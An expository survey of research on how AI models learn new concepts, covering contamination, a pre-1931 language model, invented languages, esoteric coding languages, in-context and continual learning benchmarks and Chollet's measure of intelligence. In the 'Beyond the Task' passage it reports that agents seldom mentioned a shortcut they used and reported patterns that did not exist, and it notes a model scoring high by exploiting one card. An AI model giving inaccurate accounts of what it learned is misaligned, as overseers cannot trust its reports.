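Researchers can search the training data of a few open models directly. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) searched OLMo 2's training data for short sequences from 21 constructed languages, such as Esperanto and Klingon. But a search for exact sequences will miss a paraphrase or an English explanation of a grammatical rule.

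A new basic concept may differ only in degree from a new combination of familiar ones, and no search could remove this difficulty. For example, a teacher could explain the programming statement x = x + 1 to the mathematician using only familiar ideas, as "rub out the number in the box and write the next one". If every concept that can be taught combines older ones in this way, there is no sharp line between the two kinds.

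### Teaching Python to a model from 1930

One way to avoid contamination is to train a model only on text from before the concept existed. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a second model on text from the modern web, using the same architecture and the same amount of computing.

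Levine and colleagues tested pairs of such models, in several sizes, on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by a description of the function to write. A model solved a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts was correct. This is a generous standard, because a model that is right only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

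Even so, the pre-1931 models did far worse than the web-trained ones, which had seen code in training. The pre-1931 models improved with size, but slowly.

One of talkie's successes was a problem called decode_shift. The prompt contains a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model has to write the function that decodes it. If *a* is 0 and *z* is 25, the letter at position *p* moves to

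(*p* + 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, so that the count returns to *a* after *z*. The letter *y* is at position 24. Adding 5 gives 29, the remainder is 3, and *y* becomes *d*. Decoding reverses this: 3 − 5 is −2, which Python converts to 24, and *d* becomes *y* again. Talkie copied the encoding function and changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus sign, which is the right answer.

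Levine and colleagues write that this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but the evidence is weak. The function contains four arithmetic signs. Suppose a program with no understanding copies the function and replaces one sign at random with a different one, choosing among addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and remainder. Only one of the 16 possible edits is correct, but in 100 attempts the program would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or 99.8%. Talkie may have been right much more often than one time in 16, but a score that counts any success in 100 attempts cannot show it.

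Ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet are ancient, so only the notation was unfamiliar to talkie. All the correct programs from the pre-1931 models were either single lines, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt. None was an original program that used loops or stored values.

Some later text had also leaked into the training data, because documents can be misdated and old books can have modern introductions. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If text about postwar politics got through the filter, text about computers may have too. That would make talkie's successes less impressive, but its failures would still count against it.

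Poor transcription may explain some of these failures. Most of the old text exists only on paper, and the software that reads scanned pages makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The gap between talkie and its twin therefore reflects transcription errors as well as missing knowledge.

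The gap nearly disappears when the models get far more examples. *talkie-1930-coder* is a version of talkie further trained on 100,000 records of AI agents doing software engineering. It solves 4.48% of the problems in a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real faults in software projects. The web-trained twin solves 5.75% after similar training, according to Featherless' *talkie-web-coder*, and the margins of error overlap. Both scores are low, but they suggest that a model first trained on pre-1931 text can learn to program about as well as its twin. It needs a huge number of examples to do so, like the imagined office system that needed ten thousand to learn a new skill.

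Sloan (2026) writes in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* that a smart person from the 1930s could learn Python without any problem, but that talkie can't, "not really". He adds that the published tests are only preliminary. Talkie is also a weak model by current standards. Levine and colleagues planned a GPT-3-level model as their next step, so talkie is less capable than that 2020 system. Its failure is weak evidence of what a model as large as today's best systems could learn if trained only on pre-1931 text, and there may not be enough of that text to train one.

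### Invented and rare languages

To test current models, researchers have to find or invent material that is not on the web. Languages are useful for this because a learner can show understanding by translating new sentences.

Language models translate existing constructed languages better when the vocabulary is familiar. Interlingua borrows its words from European languages, so "dignity" is *dignitate*, while Kotava's words are invented and resemble those of no natural language. Jeong and colleagues tested ten open models on translation and scored the output by its overlap with a correct version. When translating into English, the models averaged 35.2 for languages with borrowed vocabulary and 14.5 for those with invented vocabulary. Dictionary entries in the prompt helped more with invented vocabulary, raising Qwen3.5-9B's score by 9.8 points, compared with 5.1 for borrowed vocabulary.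 Much of the models' apparent skill with constructed languages therefore came from their prior training on natural languages.

Liu and colleagues removed this advantage by inventing a language called Camlang. Each of its grammatical features occurs in some human language, but as far as they know, no language combines them all. They wrote a grammar book and a dictionary, and translated a set of common-sense questions into Camlang. GPT-5 answered 98% correctly in English and 47% in Camlang. In Camlang, the other models scored as low as 21%, while one person with the same two books scored 87%. Liu and colleagues also checked the models' reasoning and found that most correct answers came from matching individual words to the dictionary without properly analyzing the grammar.

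One participant is enough to show that a person can learn Camlang, but not to show how well people usually do. Camlang also tests something slightly different from the few-shot criterion, because its grammar book states the rules that a few-shot learner would have to work out from examples.

In International Linguistics Olympiad problems, contestants must work out the rules behind a small set of translated phrases from an unfamiliar language, then use those rules to translate new phrases. In a made-up example, *tabuka* means "my house", *tabumi* means "your house" and *nerika* means "my dog", so "your dog" should be *nerimi*. Real problems involve many interacting rules.

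Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 olympiad, which covered languages including Iquito, Komnzo and Central Alaskan Yup'ik. For an open competition among small models, members of the olympiad's jury uploaded the problems to a private store, and before the contest began, the submitted models ran without internet access. The researchers also tested 15 larger existing models and found that the strongest might know something about some of the languages, but that this knowledge did not significantly help them solve the problems.

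The jury then graded answers from five systems by the rules it uses for students, without knowing which system had written which answer. Sánchez and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the 70 needed for a gold medal. It would have placed fourth among the 255 contestants, secondary school students representing their countries. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. Earlier studies had found that even the strongest models did badly on such problems.

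This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn an unfamiliar system from a few examples. However, olympiad problems are new combinations of features that occur in many languages, such as verbs and suffixes. The jury also noticed that students tended to build one compact analysis for a whole problem, while models worked question by question and sometimes gave contradictory accounts of the same rule. Even the strongest models missed broad patterns that students had found.

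### Unusual programming languages and altered rules

The results for programming languages depend heavily on the harness. Sharma and Chopra gave five models 80 short problems, such as sorting numbers or checking whether brackets match. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. The models then had to solve the same problems in five deliberately awkward languages, with the documentation in the prompt. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages, even with up to five rounds of feedback from running its code.

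Adding three worked programs to the prompt raised the average by 0.8 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The abstract of a workshop version of *EsoLang-Bench* concludes that such examples mainly activate what a model learned in training and do not produce genuine learning.

A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models a harness in which they could save files and run code without limit. GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages. On Brainfuck it solved 79 of 80, compared with two when it had only the documentation. It usually wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing Brainfuck directly. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4's score fell to 29 of 80, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27.

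Using Python is a compensatory strategy, but a sensible person might do the same. A generator works only if its author knows what each Brainfuck command does. So GPT-5.4 had either learned the rules or already knew them, and its difficulty was the bookkeeping needed to write long programs by hand. Its 29 solutions without the generators also show that much of the original failure came from the lack of tools.

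Brainfuck has been public for decades, so these results cannot rule out prior knowledge. CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) uses an invented language that its creator keeps private. The model gets a list of symbols, one example program with its output, and up to 50 attempts to write a program that solves a simple problem. Nine of the first 16 models solved exactly one-sixth of the problems, the same share that can be solved without knowing the language. Those models were from 2025, but the test would work equally well for newer ones as long as the language stays secret.

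Problems with altered rules test whether a model can set aside what it already knows. Multiplication normally comes before addition, so 2 + 3 × 4 is 14. If a problem states that addition comes first, the answer is 20. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a model that ignored such a change and calculated as usual. On a set of problems with altered rules, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 41.2%, down from 74.8%, and one with 3 billion scored 36.0%, down from 64.2%. Both models are small and old, so these scores don't establish a limit on current systems. The altered rule is also easy to understand but hard to follow because it conflicts with a strong habit, and people make mistakes of this kind too.

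A much stronger model can still fail when it has to use familiar rules in an unfamiliar way. In *RetroChessBench*, Pricope (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on chess puzzles in which the solver has to reconstruct the moves that led to a given position. Astra produced the required answer in 2 of 24 attempts without tools and 6 of 24 when it could run code.

One puzzle required reaching a position in exactly 45 single moves. Astra found a way to do it in 47 and ruled out 45 on the grounds that a pawn blocked the bishop's path, but the bishop could pass before the pawn arrived. Astra had assumed that the order of moves in one possible game held in every possible game.

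Pricope suspects that models have seen few worked explanations of such puzzles, but did not measure this. He chose the 12 puzzles partly because models had failed them, so the scores do not represent Astra's general ability at reverse chess. Most chess players would find these puzzles hard too. The result is therefore weak evidence that Astra lacks something ordinary people have, though Astra definitely made a reasoning error in the bishop example.

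### How few, how new, and compared with whom

The criterion as stated sets no number of examples, no degree of novelty and no comparison group. Researchers have made very different choices.

| Test | What the learner receives | People in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot matching task | One image of a character | Participants who worked quickly, with no reward for accuracy |
| Camlang | A grammar book and a dictionary | One person |
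| Linguistics olympiad | A small set of data from each language | 255 students on national teams |
| Epoch AI's unfamiliar game | Up to ten plays | Paid participants with a bonus for high scores |

To make the comparison fair, Epoch AI, a research group, had participants play through a text interface similar to the one the AI agents used, and counted only their final two plays. Participants earned a 25% bonus for a score labelled "better than AI" and 50% for one labelled "expert performance". Omniglot's participants had no such incentive, so a machine that narrowly beat them might have lost to people who were trying harder. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, was compared with some of the best young puzzle solvers in the world. An ordinary adult would probably score far below the model, so a rule that required a gold medal would wrongly fail many systems.

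The number of examples is also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out what the learner already knew. One network that Lake and colleagues tested was given a single image of each new character, but its error rate on the matching task was 13.7% after training on 30 alphabets and about 30% after training on five. They think five alphabets are closer to the experience a person brings. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* counts learning as truly one-shot only if the system starts with no outside data. No person could meet that condition because, as Lake and colleagues note, people never learn from scratch.

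Test designers have to trade the difficulty of a new concept against proof that it is new. Current models can learn some new combinations of familiar parts, as the olympiad results show, so a threshold that requires only this no longer excludes the strongest models. A threshold that required learning a new basic part would be harder to pass by recombination, but nobody could confirm that the part was new to a model trained on the web.

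Testing with only one fixed number of examples can also give the wrong verdict. In the 2018 figures for handwritten characters, people's accuracy rose from 57.3% after one example to 70.1% after two. A system that was right 65% of the time however many examples it received would do better than people after one example and worse after two. Testing both people and machines with several different numbers of examples would expose this by showing how much each additional example helped.

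## Learning within a session and learning that lasts

In-context learning doesn't change a model's weights, so a system can learn quickly from examples in a prompt and still lose what it learned when the session ends. Continual learning means gaining skills over weeks or months of use and keeping them without losing earlier ones. A new employee learns in both ways, following a colleague's demonstration on her first morning and doing the job much better six months later than she did that week.

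### Four pairs and a question

Suppose a prompt contains four pairs of numbers and an unfinished fifth:

3 → 10, 5 → 16, 2 → 7, 8 → 25, 6 → ?

The rule is "multiply by three and add one", so the answer is 19. A language model processes the prompt as follows:

1. It splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers, and the ones each layer of the network computes from them, are called activations.
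2. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier positions to later ones. After several layers, the position of the last arrow holds information about all four pairs.
3. From the activations at that position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. If it has worked out the rule, "19" gets the highest probability.

If the user deletes the four pairs and asks what goes with 6, the model can only guess. Researchers have proposed three main explanations of what happens in the second step.

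On the recognition account, the model already knows the task from training and uses the pairs only to identify it. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues put this in probabilistic terms in 2021:

P(task | pairs) ∝ P(pairs | task) × P(task)

The model starts with a set of familiar tasks, some more common than others, and the example pairs rule out most of them. "Add seven" fits 3 → 10, but it would turn 5 into 12, which doesn't match the second pair.

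If the model is copying, it looks for an earlier passage like the current one and repeats what came next. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a circuit that does this and called it an induction head. If the prompt ended with "5 →", the circuit would find the earlier 5 and copy 16. But the prompt has no earlier 6 for the circuit to find, and copying from the nearest number would give the wrong answer.

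The third account is that the activations carry out a learning procedure. The model might start with a rough rule, such as "double it", which gives 6 instead of 10 and 10 instead of 16, and then raise the multiplier to reduce the errors. Training adjusts the weights in a similar way, but here only the activations change.

### Evidence for each account

In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues found strong evidence for recognition. They gave models examples of classification tasks, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy barely fell. Random labels should have misled a model that was learning the task from the examples, so these models were probably using the examples mainly to identify the kind of task.

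In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, so that good reviews were marked negative. Small models mostly ignored the reversal, but large ones began to follow it. Jane Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so models could not recognise anything familiar in them. Performance with these symbols improved with larger models and more examples, whereas the part of performance they attributed to recognition improved little.

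Timing is part of the evidence for copying. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, just when models become much better at using earlier text. They also showed that the heads caused this improvement in very small models, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

Evidence that models run a learning procedure within a session comes mainly from small networks trained only on numerical problems. Shivam Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that such a network could fit a new linear rule from examples about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues then showed that a simple attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent, the method used to reduce error in training, and that small trained networks behave much as if they were doing this.

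These accounts can all be true of the same model on different prompts. The difference matters here because a model can pass a test of learning by recognizing a rule it already knows. If it has seen "multiply by three and add one" thousands of times, a correct answer shows only that it can recognize the rule. Working the rule out from the pairs involves at least some of what a person does with an unfamiliar task.

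### Learning procedures can be narrow too

In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues tried to separate recognition from learning by controlling everything a network had trained on. They trained networks on linear rules and varied how many different rules each network saw. With few rules, a network relied on recognition, treating each new problem as if it followed one of the rules from training, even when it didn't. Above a threshold of many thousands of rules, the network did something more like learning and solved new linear problems almost as well as the best statistical method.

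Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks on more than one family of functions, such as straight lines and sine waves, then tested them on functions outside those families. The networks could identify from the examples they were given which family applied, but they predicted poorly when the examples came from a blend of two families.

A network that can fit any straight line but no unfamiliar curve has a real learning procedure, but one as narrow as the handwriting program BPL's. Both experiments used small networks with no language, so they show how a false pass can happen but not how far today's models can generalize beyond their training.

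*Beyond the Task* (2026) tests whether current models use patterns that exist only in the session. AI agents handled a series of requests, such as finding an item, while an unstated pattern indicated the right room. GPT-6.1 Sol went to the right room first 23 percentage points more often with the pattern than without it, and needed 23% fewer steps. When the pattern then indicated the wrong room, the agent still went there 59% of the time, compared with 34% by chance, which suggests it had learned the pattern.

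GPT-6.1 Sol mentioned the shortcut in only 7% of episodes, so a tester who asked it what it had learned would usually have missed the learning. Agents also reported patterns in 27% to 67% of the episodes that had none. A change in performance is therefore better evidence of learning than a model's own report. Still, an association between a clue and a room is simple enough for a copying mechanism to handle.

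### Learning from a manual

Much of what people learn at work comes from documents. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can also absorb new knowledge from supplied material and reason with it, an ability the paper calls context learning. Domain experts wrote 500 bodies of material, including the laws of fictional countries, invented programming languages and manuals for imaginary products, with 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so prior knowledge should have little effect on scores.

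The ten models tested solved 17.2% on average with the material, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These results date from February 2026, and the models are several generations old, so the scores don't show what the strongest systems can do in December.

The grading is also very strict. A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and missing one fails the whole answer, though many competent employees would miss one requirement in sixteen on a first reading. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently, would pass a typical task only about 25% of the time (0.92^16.6). A score near GPT-5.1's could therefore come from answers that are mostly right. About a third of GPT-5.1's failed answers broke formatting instructions, which is a different fault from failing to learn.

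Models did worst when they had to work out a law from experimental data or act within a simulated environment. They solved 11.8% of these tasks on average, about six percentage points less than when the material stated the rules. This fits the earlier finding that models applied Camlang's grammar book poorly, and it indicates that discovering rules is even harder for them than applying stated ones.

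Models had trouble even with stated rules. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traces 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its material, and 71.6% to an explicit statement. Twelve existing methods for helping models use such material gave only limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt.

Passing CL-bench would be good evidence that a system can learn within a session. It would not show whether the system retains what it learned the next day, because each body of material is used for at most a dozen tasks and the system doesn't have to remember any of it afterwards.

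### The new employee criterion

The stronger criterion is that a general system should improve at a job over months, as a new employee does. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for something much more modest. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses it to mean carrying what a player learned in one level of a game into the next, which may take minutes.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) offers a definition that covers any length of time:

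(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is everything the harness stores outside them, such as notes and programs, and e is new experience. U is whatever process turns experience into changes to θ or s. A system learns continually if these changes improve its later work and preserve useful earlier abilities. Under this definition, the weights can stay fixed as long as the stored material changes.

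To test the criterion, an investigator can give one system a long series of related jobs and run a second copy that forgets everything after each job. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call the difference between the two copies' scores the gain. They divide it by the most the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (score with history − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

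A system that scores 70 out of 100 with its history and 60 without it has gained 10 of the 40 points it could have gained, or 25%. Another system that scores 85 either way is better at the job, but its gain is zero. This comparison prevents a system from passing just because it was good from the start. It can also wrongly fail a system that starts at the maximum and has nothing left to learn, so the jobs must include something that nobody could know in advance.

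In one of the tests, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews whose tables and columns have obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers such details needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain across six fields, 25.4%, with its full history in the prompt. It gained 18.2% when it relied on its own notes instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and 7.8% with its own notes. A more elaborate memory system called ACE cost the most to run and gained 8.6%. Agents often stuck with early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. In a set of tasks about medical studies, the best system learned almost nothing.

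The full history worked best partly because each series had only tens of problems. Months of work would not fit in a prompt, so a system would have to compress its experience, and these systems lost much of their gain when they did that. Asawa and colleagues did not test any systems that updated their weights.

### Scores that can hide a lack of learning

*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. It contains 120 tasks from 89 occupations. Each task has five assignments that build on earlier ones, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks.

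These figures don't show how much the agent learned. An agent that learned nothing but had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would complete all five about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). It would pass about 46% of all assignments, because a failure would prevent it from reaching the later ones. This is very close to the reported result. The real agent may have learned a good deal while the assignments became harder, but only a comparison with a copy that retains nothing between assignments could show it. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) includes such a comparison, running five series of 100 small tasks both in sequence and independently.

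The clearest recent progress is on a board game that Epoch AI uses to test models. In July, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that leading models showed little sign of learning from experience, with scores staying flat over 30 playthroughs. By October, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reported gains. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models reached two or three more. The models' weights were fixed, so most of the gain must have come from the agents' notes and automatic summaries of earlier play.

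This result is limited as evidence of lasting improvement. Extending runs from ten playthroughs to 18 had little effect, and Epoch AI dropped the longer runs. An outside audit in July also found that agents' notes contained uncorrected contradictions and were filled with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. The uncorrected notes are the clearer difference from a new human employee, who might also stop improving after ten attempts but would normally correct her notes.

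GPT-6 Astra's results show why a high score is not enough. It got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, which Epoch AI has since banned. The best human player had used the same card, so the discovery was legitimate, but it let Astra avoid most of the strategy the test was meant to measure.

### Notes against weights

Some researchers think a system with fixed weights can never be fully general, however good its notes are. The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a well-known version of this argument in June 2025. He imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has never played. He argued that no instructions would let the tenth student play well. On this view, notes can store facts about a job but not the skill of doing it.

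Dou and colleagues take the opposing view, arguing that a model given the right material can specialise immediately, without expensive retraining or catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* traces research on this problem back to 1989. Because of this problem, a system that updates its weights every night could lose an old skill each time it gains a new one, and fail the second half of the criterion.

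Another reason to doubt that fixed weights rule out learning is that a computer can do new things after someone installs a program, even though its processor stays the same. Similarly, an agent can save programs as well as facts. An agent that writes and keeps a working tool has stored a skill in a form that Patel's saxophone students could not use.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared the two methods on one scale using ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, a solver sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A learner worked through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule came back several times with new grids, often after a long gap. The penalty was one point for each wrong answer or requested example, and 16 points for failing a puzzle.

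Afterwards Lenton and colleagues stopped all learning and tested each learner on new puzzles with the 25 familiar rules and on 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. The table shows the share of costs each method saved compared with a copy that kept nothing. All rows are for one small model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| What the learner kept | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notes it chose to write | −1% | −1% |
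| Every example it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A tested program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

Simply storing the examples saved 37% on familiar rules, so a lookup table can falsely pass a test of improvement on repeated work. Only testing on unseen rules can detect this. On those rules, changing the weights was the only method that helped.

This is good evidence for the weights side, but the comparison favoured weight training in one respect. The weight-trained model learned by imitating a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which had expert instructions. Lenton and colleagues partly corrected for this by letting the stronger model write notes and programs for the small one. With expert instructions for both models, this saved 34% on familiar rules but nothing measurable on unseen ones. Some of the small model's improvement also came from learning to operate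 its harness. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles with the harness and 31 with a simpler setup. After training, it solved 47 to 52, so it had also learned something about the puzzles.

The notes failed partly because of bad software. When GLM-5.3 Flash kept its own notes, it recorded a rule for every puzzle type. But the harness showed only six entries at a time, selected before the next puzzle was known, so the model saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. When explicitly told to write, test and reuse programs, GLM-5.3 Flash saved 74% on familiar rules but still saved nothing measurable on unseen ones.

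The experiment used mostly small models, and Lenton and colleagues expect that stronger ones may do better with notes. Given its results, supporters of notes still need to show that notes can make a model better at unfamiliar work. A file about last month's client helps when that client returns, but an experienced employee is also better with new clients. If notes can produce that kind of improvement, fixed weights are no obstacle to generality. So far the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that notes help with familiar work.

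### The "No Silver Bullets" agents

The strongest evidence that notes help comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% on the 25 public games by itself and 85.1% in a harness with a memory. But that harness also had the agent simulate each game in code and check its predictions, so only part of the gain came from memory.

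*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that learned the test games only through their context and their own files. The open model behind them, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, was compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. An agent made a few moves to test an idea about a game's rules, then recorded in its files the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out, and any scripts worth reusing. When its context filled up and it had to start a new one, it could still use those files. The best entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard within a nine-hour limit.

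This shows that a system can learn an unfamiliar task without changing its weights. The files kept conclusions available after the original observations were gone, as an employee's memory does on the first day of a new job.

The whole run took nine hours, and the score does not show whether an agent would play a game better a month later or learn a tenth game faster because of the first nine. To test this, Frieder's agents could return to the old games after a long gap and then try new ones, half of them with their files and half without. If the files helped only with the old games, the agents would have kept records of those games without getting better at learning new ones.

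Training the agents' weights before the games began also contributed to the results. One of the chosen entries switched after six hours to weights that had been trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. None of this training used the test games. The files could hold what an agent discovered about a game, but much of its skill at investigating games was already in the weights. Frieder credits the results to many design, training and software choices together, so they can't show how much the files contributed.

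### People who cannot form new memories

Requiring lasting memory for general intelligence is a problem because some people would fail the requirement. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, aged 27, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation and reason about a problem in front of him, and he scored 112 on an intelligence test, above the average of 100. But he forgot new people and events within minutes. He could not have improved at an office job over six months as other employees do, yet few people would say that he lacked general intelligence.

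A language model acquires its abilities through a long period of lasting change, which then stops. Molaison had likewise spent 27 years learning before his operation, so citing those years in reply doesn't separate him from the model.

A better reply is that Molaison could still learn some things. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues reported in 1997 that children who suffer similar damage early in life can also learn to read and acquire much ordinary factual knowledge at school. Amnesia is usually a partial loss. A model with fixed weights and no stored notes retains nothing after a session ends, so its deficit is more severe than Molaison's.

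Someone with severe amnesia can reason as well as other people but cannot learn some tasks that they can, because those tasks depend on experience gathered over months. Intelligence therefore doesn't require lasting learning, but AGI does if it means a system that can learn and do any intellectual task people can.

An agent could keep what it learns in files rather than in its weights, much as many people with amnesia rely on diaries and phone reminders. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of a person's memory. Their example was Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. By the same reasoning, an agent's files could count as part of its memory. To count as learning, though, the files should also make the agent better at unfamiliar tasks. Otto's notebook would fail this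 test, because it gets him to the museum but would not make him a better guide to a museum he had never visited.

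## How efficiently a system acquires new skills

An agent that keeps good notes and improves every week may still need far more practice than a person to learn a new skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposes that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and that the skills are only its product. By this standard, the imagined office system shows little intelligence however well it does its job, because it needs ten thousand examples for each new skill.

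Chollet contrasts two traditions in AI research. In 1968 Marvin Minsky described the field's aim as building machines that do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, wanted machines that could do tasks they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for. Most tests have followed Minsky's description, because a machine's skill at chess is easier to score than its ability to learn something new.

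### Why skill can be bought

An observer can infer that a person who plays chess well is good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess. The same inference fails for a program, because its developers can "buy" the skill, in Chollet's term, by building in their own knowledge of the game or by training the program on as many games as they can afford.

In an extreme case, ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet later started with Mike Knoop, released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games of its ARC-AGI-3 test. The program replays moves that people had recorded, so despite its perfect skill at those games, it could not play a new one.

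Chollet concludes that doing a task well demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. That would rule out nearly every task used to showcase AI. Of the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage, only learning an unfamiliar video game comes close to qualifying. Critics often say that a task requires intelligence until a machine does it. Chollet thinks they are often right to change their minds, because the intelligence was in the people who wrote the program.

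### The formula

For a single task, Chollet's measure has roughly this form:

intelligence ≈ skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches. Priors are what it starts with that is relevant to the task, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how far the situations in the final test differ from those in practice.

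Chollet defines these quantities by the length of computer programs. Generalisation difficulty depends on two programs, the shortest that would handle the practice perfectly and the shortest that would do well enough in the test. It is the share of the test program that someone would still have to write if they already had the practice program and the untrained system. If the practice program also does well enough in the test, the difficulty is zero.

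He gives the example of a learner that has to label points on a line. It sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The very short rule "anything above zero is true" fits both points, so storing them seems unnecessary. But the rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A learner that had stored the earlier points and copied the label of the nearest one would have labelled −0.1 correctly, because it is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one.

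To illustrate the formula with made-up numbers, suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 80 at an unfamiliar card game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. One needs 0.3 units of experience and the other needs 0.7.

80 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 100

80 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 50

The slower learner plays equally well but gets half the score. If the developers of a third system build in the whole solution, it also reaches 80, but it has nothing left to generalise, so its difficulty and score are both 0.

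The full formula averages such results over a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope, and weights each task by how much people value it. It counts only information that is relevant and new to the learner. If a fast learner has learned all it needs after ten rounds, another ninety identical rounds do not lower its score, but all hundred count against a slow learner that needs them. Irrelevant knowledge has almost no effect on the score, so knowing French is no disadvantage in the card game.

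Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. In practice, it serves as a guide to designing tests. Chollet says his definition is meant to be useful, not the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, which is all a criterion for AGI requires.

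Chollet's theory also makes the line between near-AGI and AGI less sharp. He writes that general intelligence "is not a binary property" and that people are specialists too. They are very good at finding a short route through points on a map, but worse than a simple mechanical rule at finding the longest one. They can pack shapes in two or three dimensions but can barely do it in four. So a system can be general only over a stated scope, and someone has to choose that scope and how efficient the system must be within it. ARC Prize chose the range of skills that people can learn as the scope and human efficiency as the standard.

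### From coloured grids to games without instructions

A fair comparison of learning speed needs tasks for which people and machines start with the same relevant knowledge. Chollet proposed limiting the tasks to what psychologists call core knowledge, which infants seem to have very early. Infants expect objects to persist and move as wholes, expect some things to act for a purpose, and have a rough sense of small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles built on this principle.

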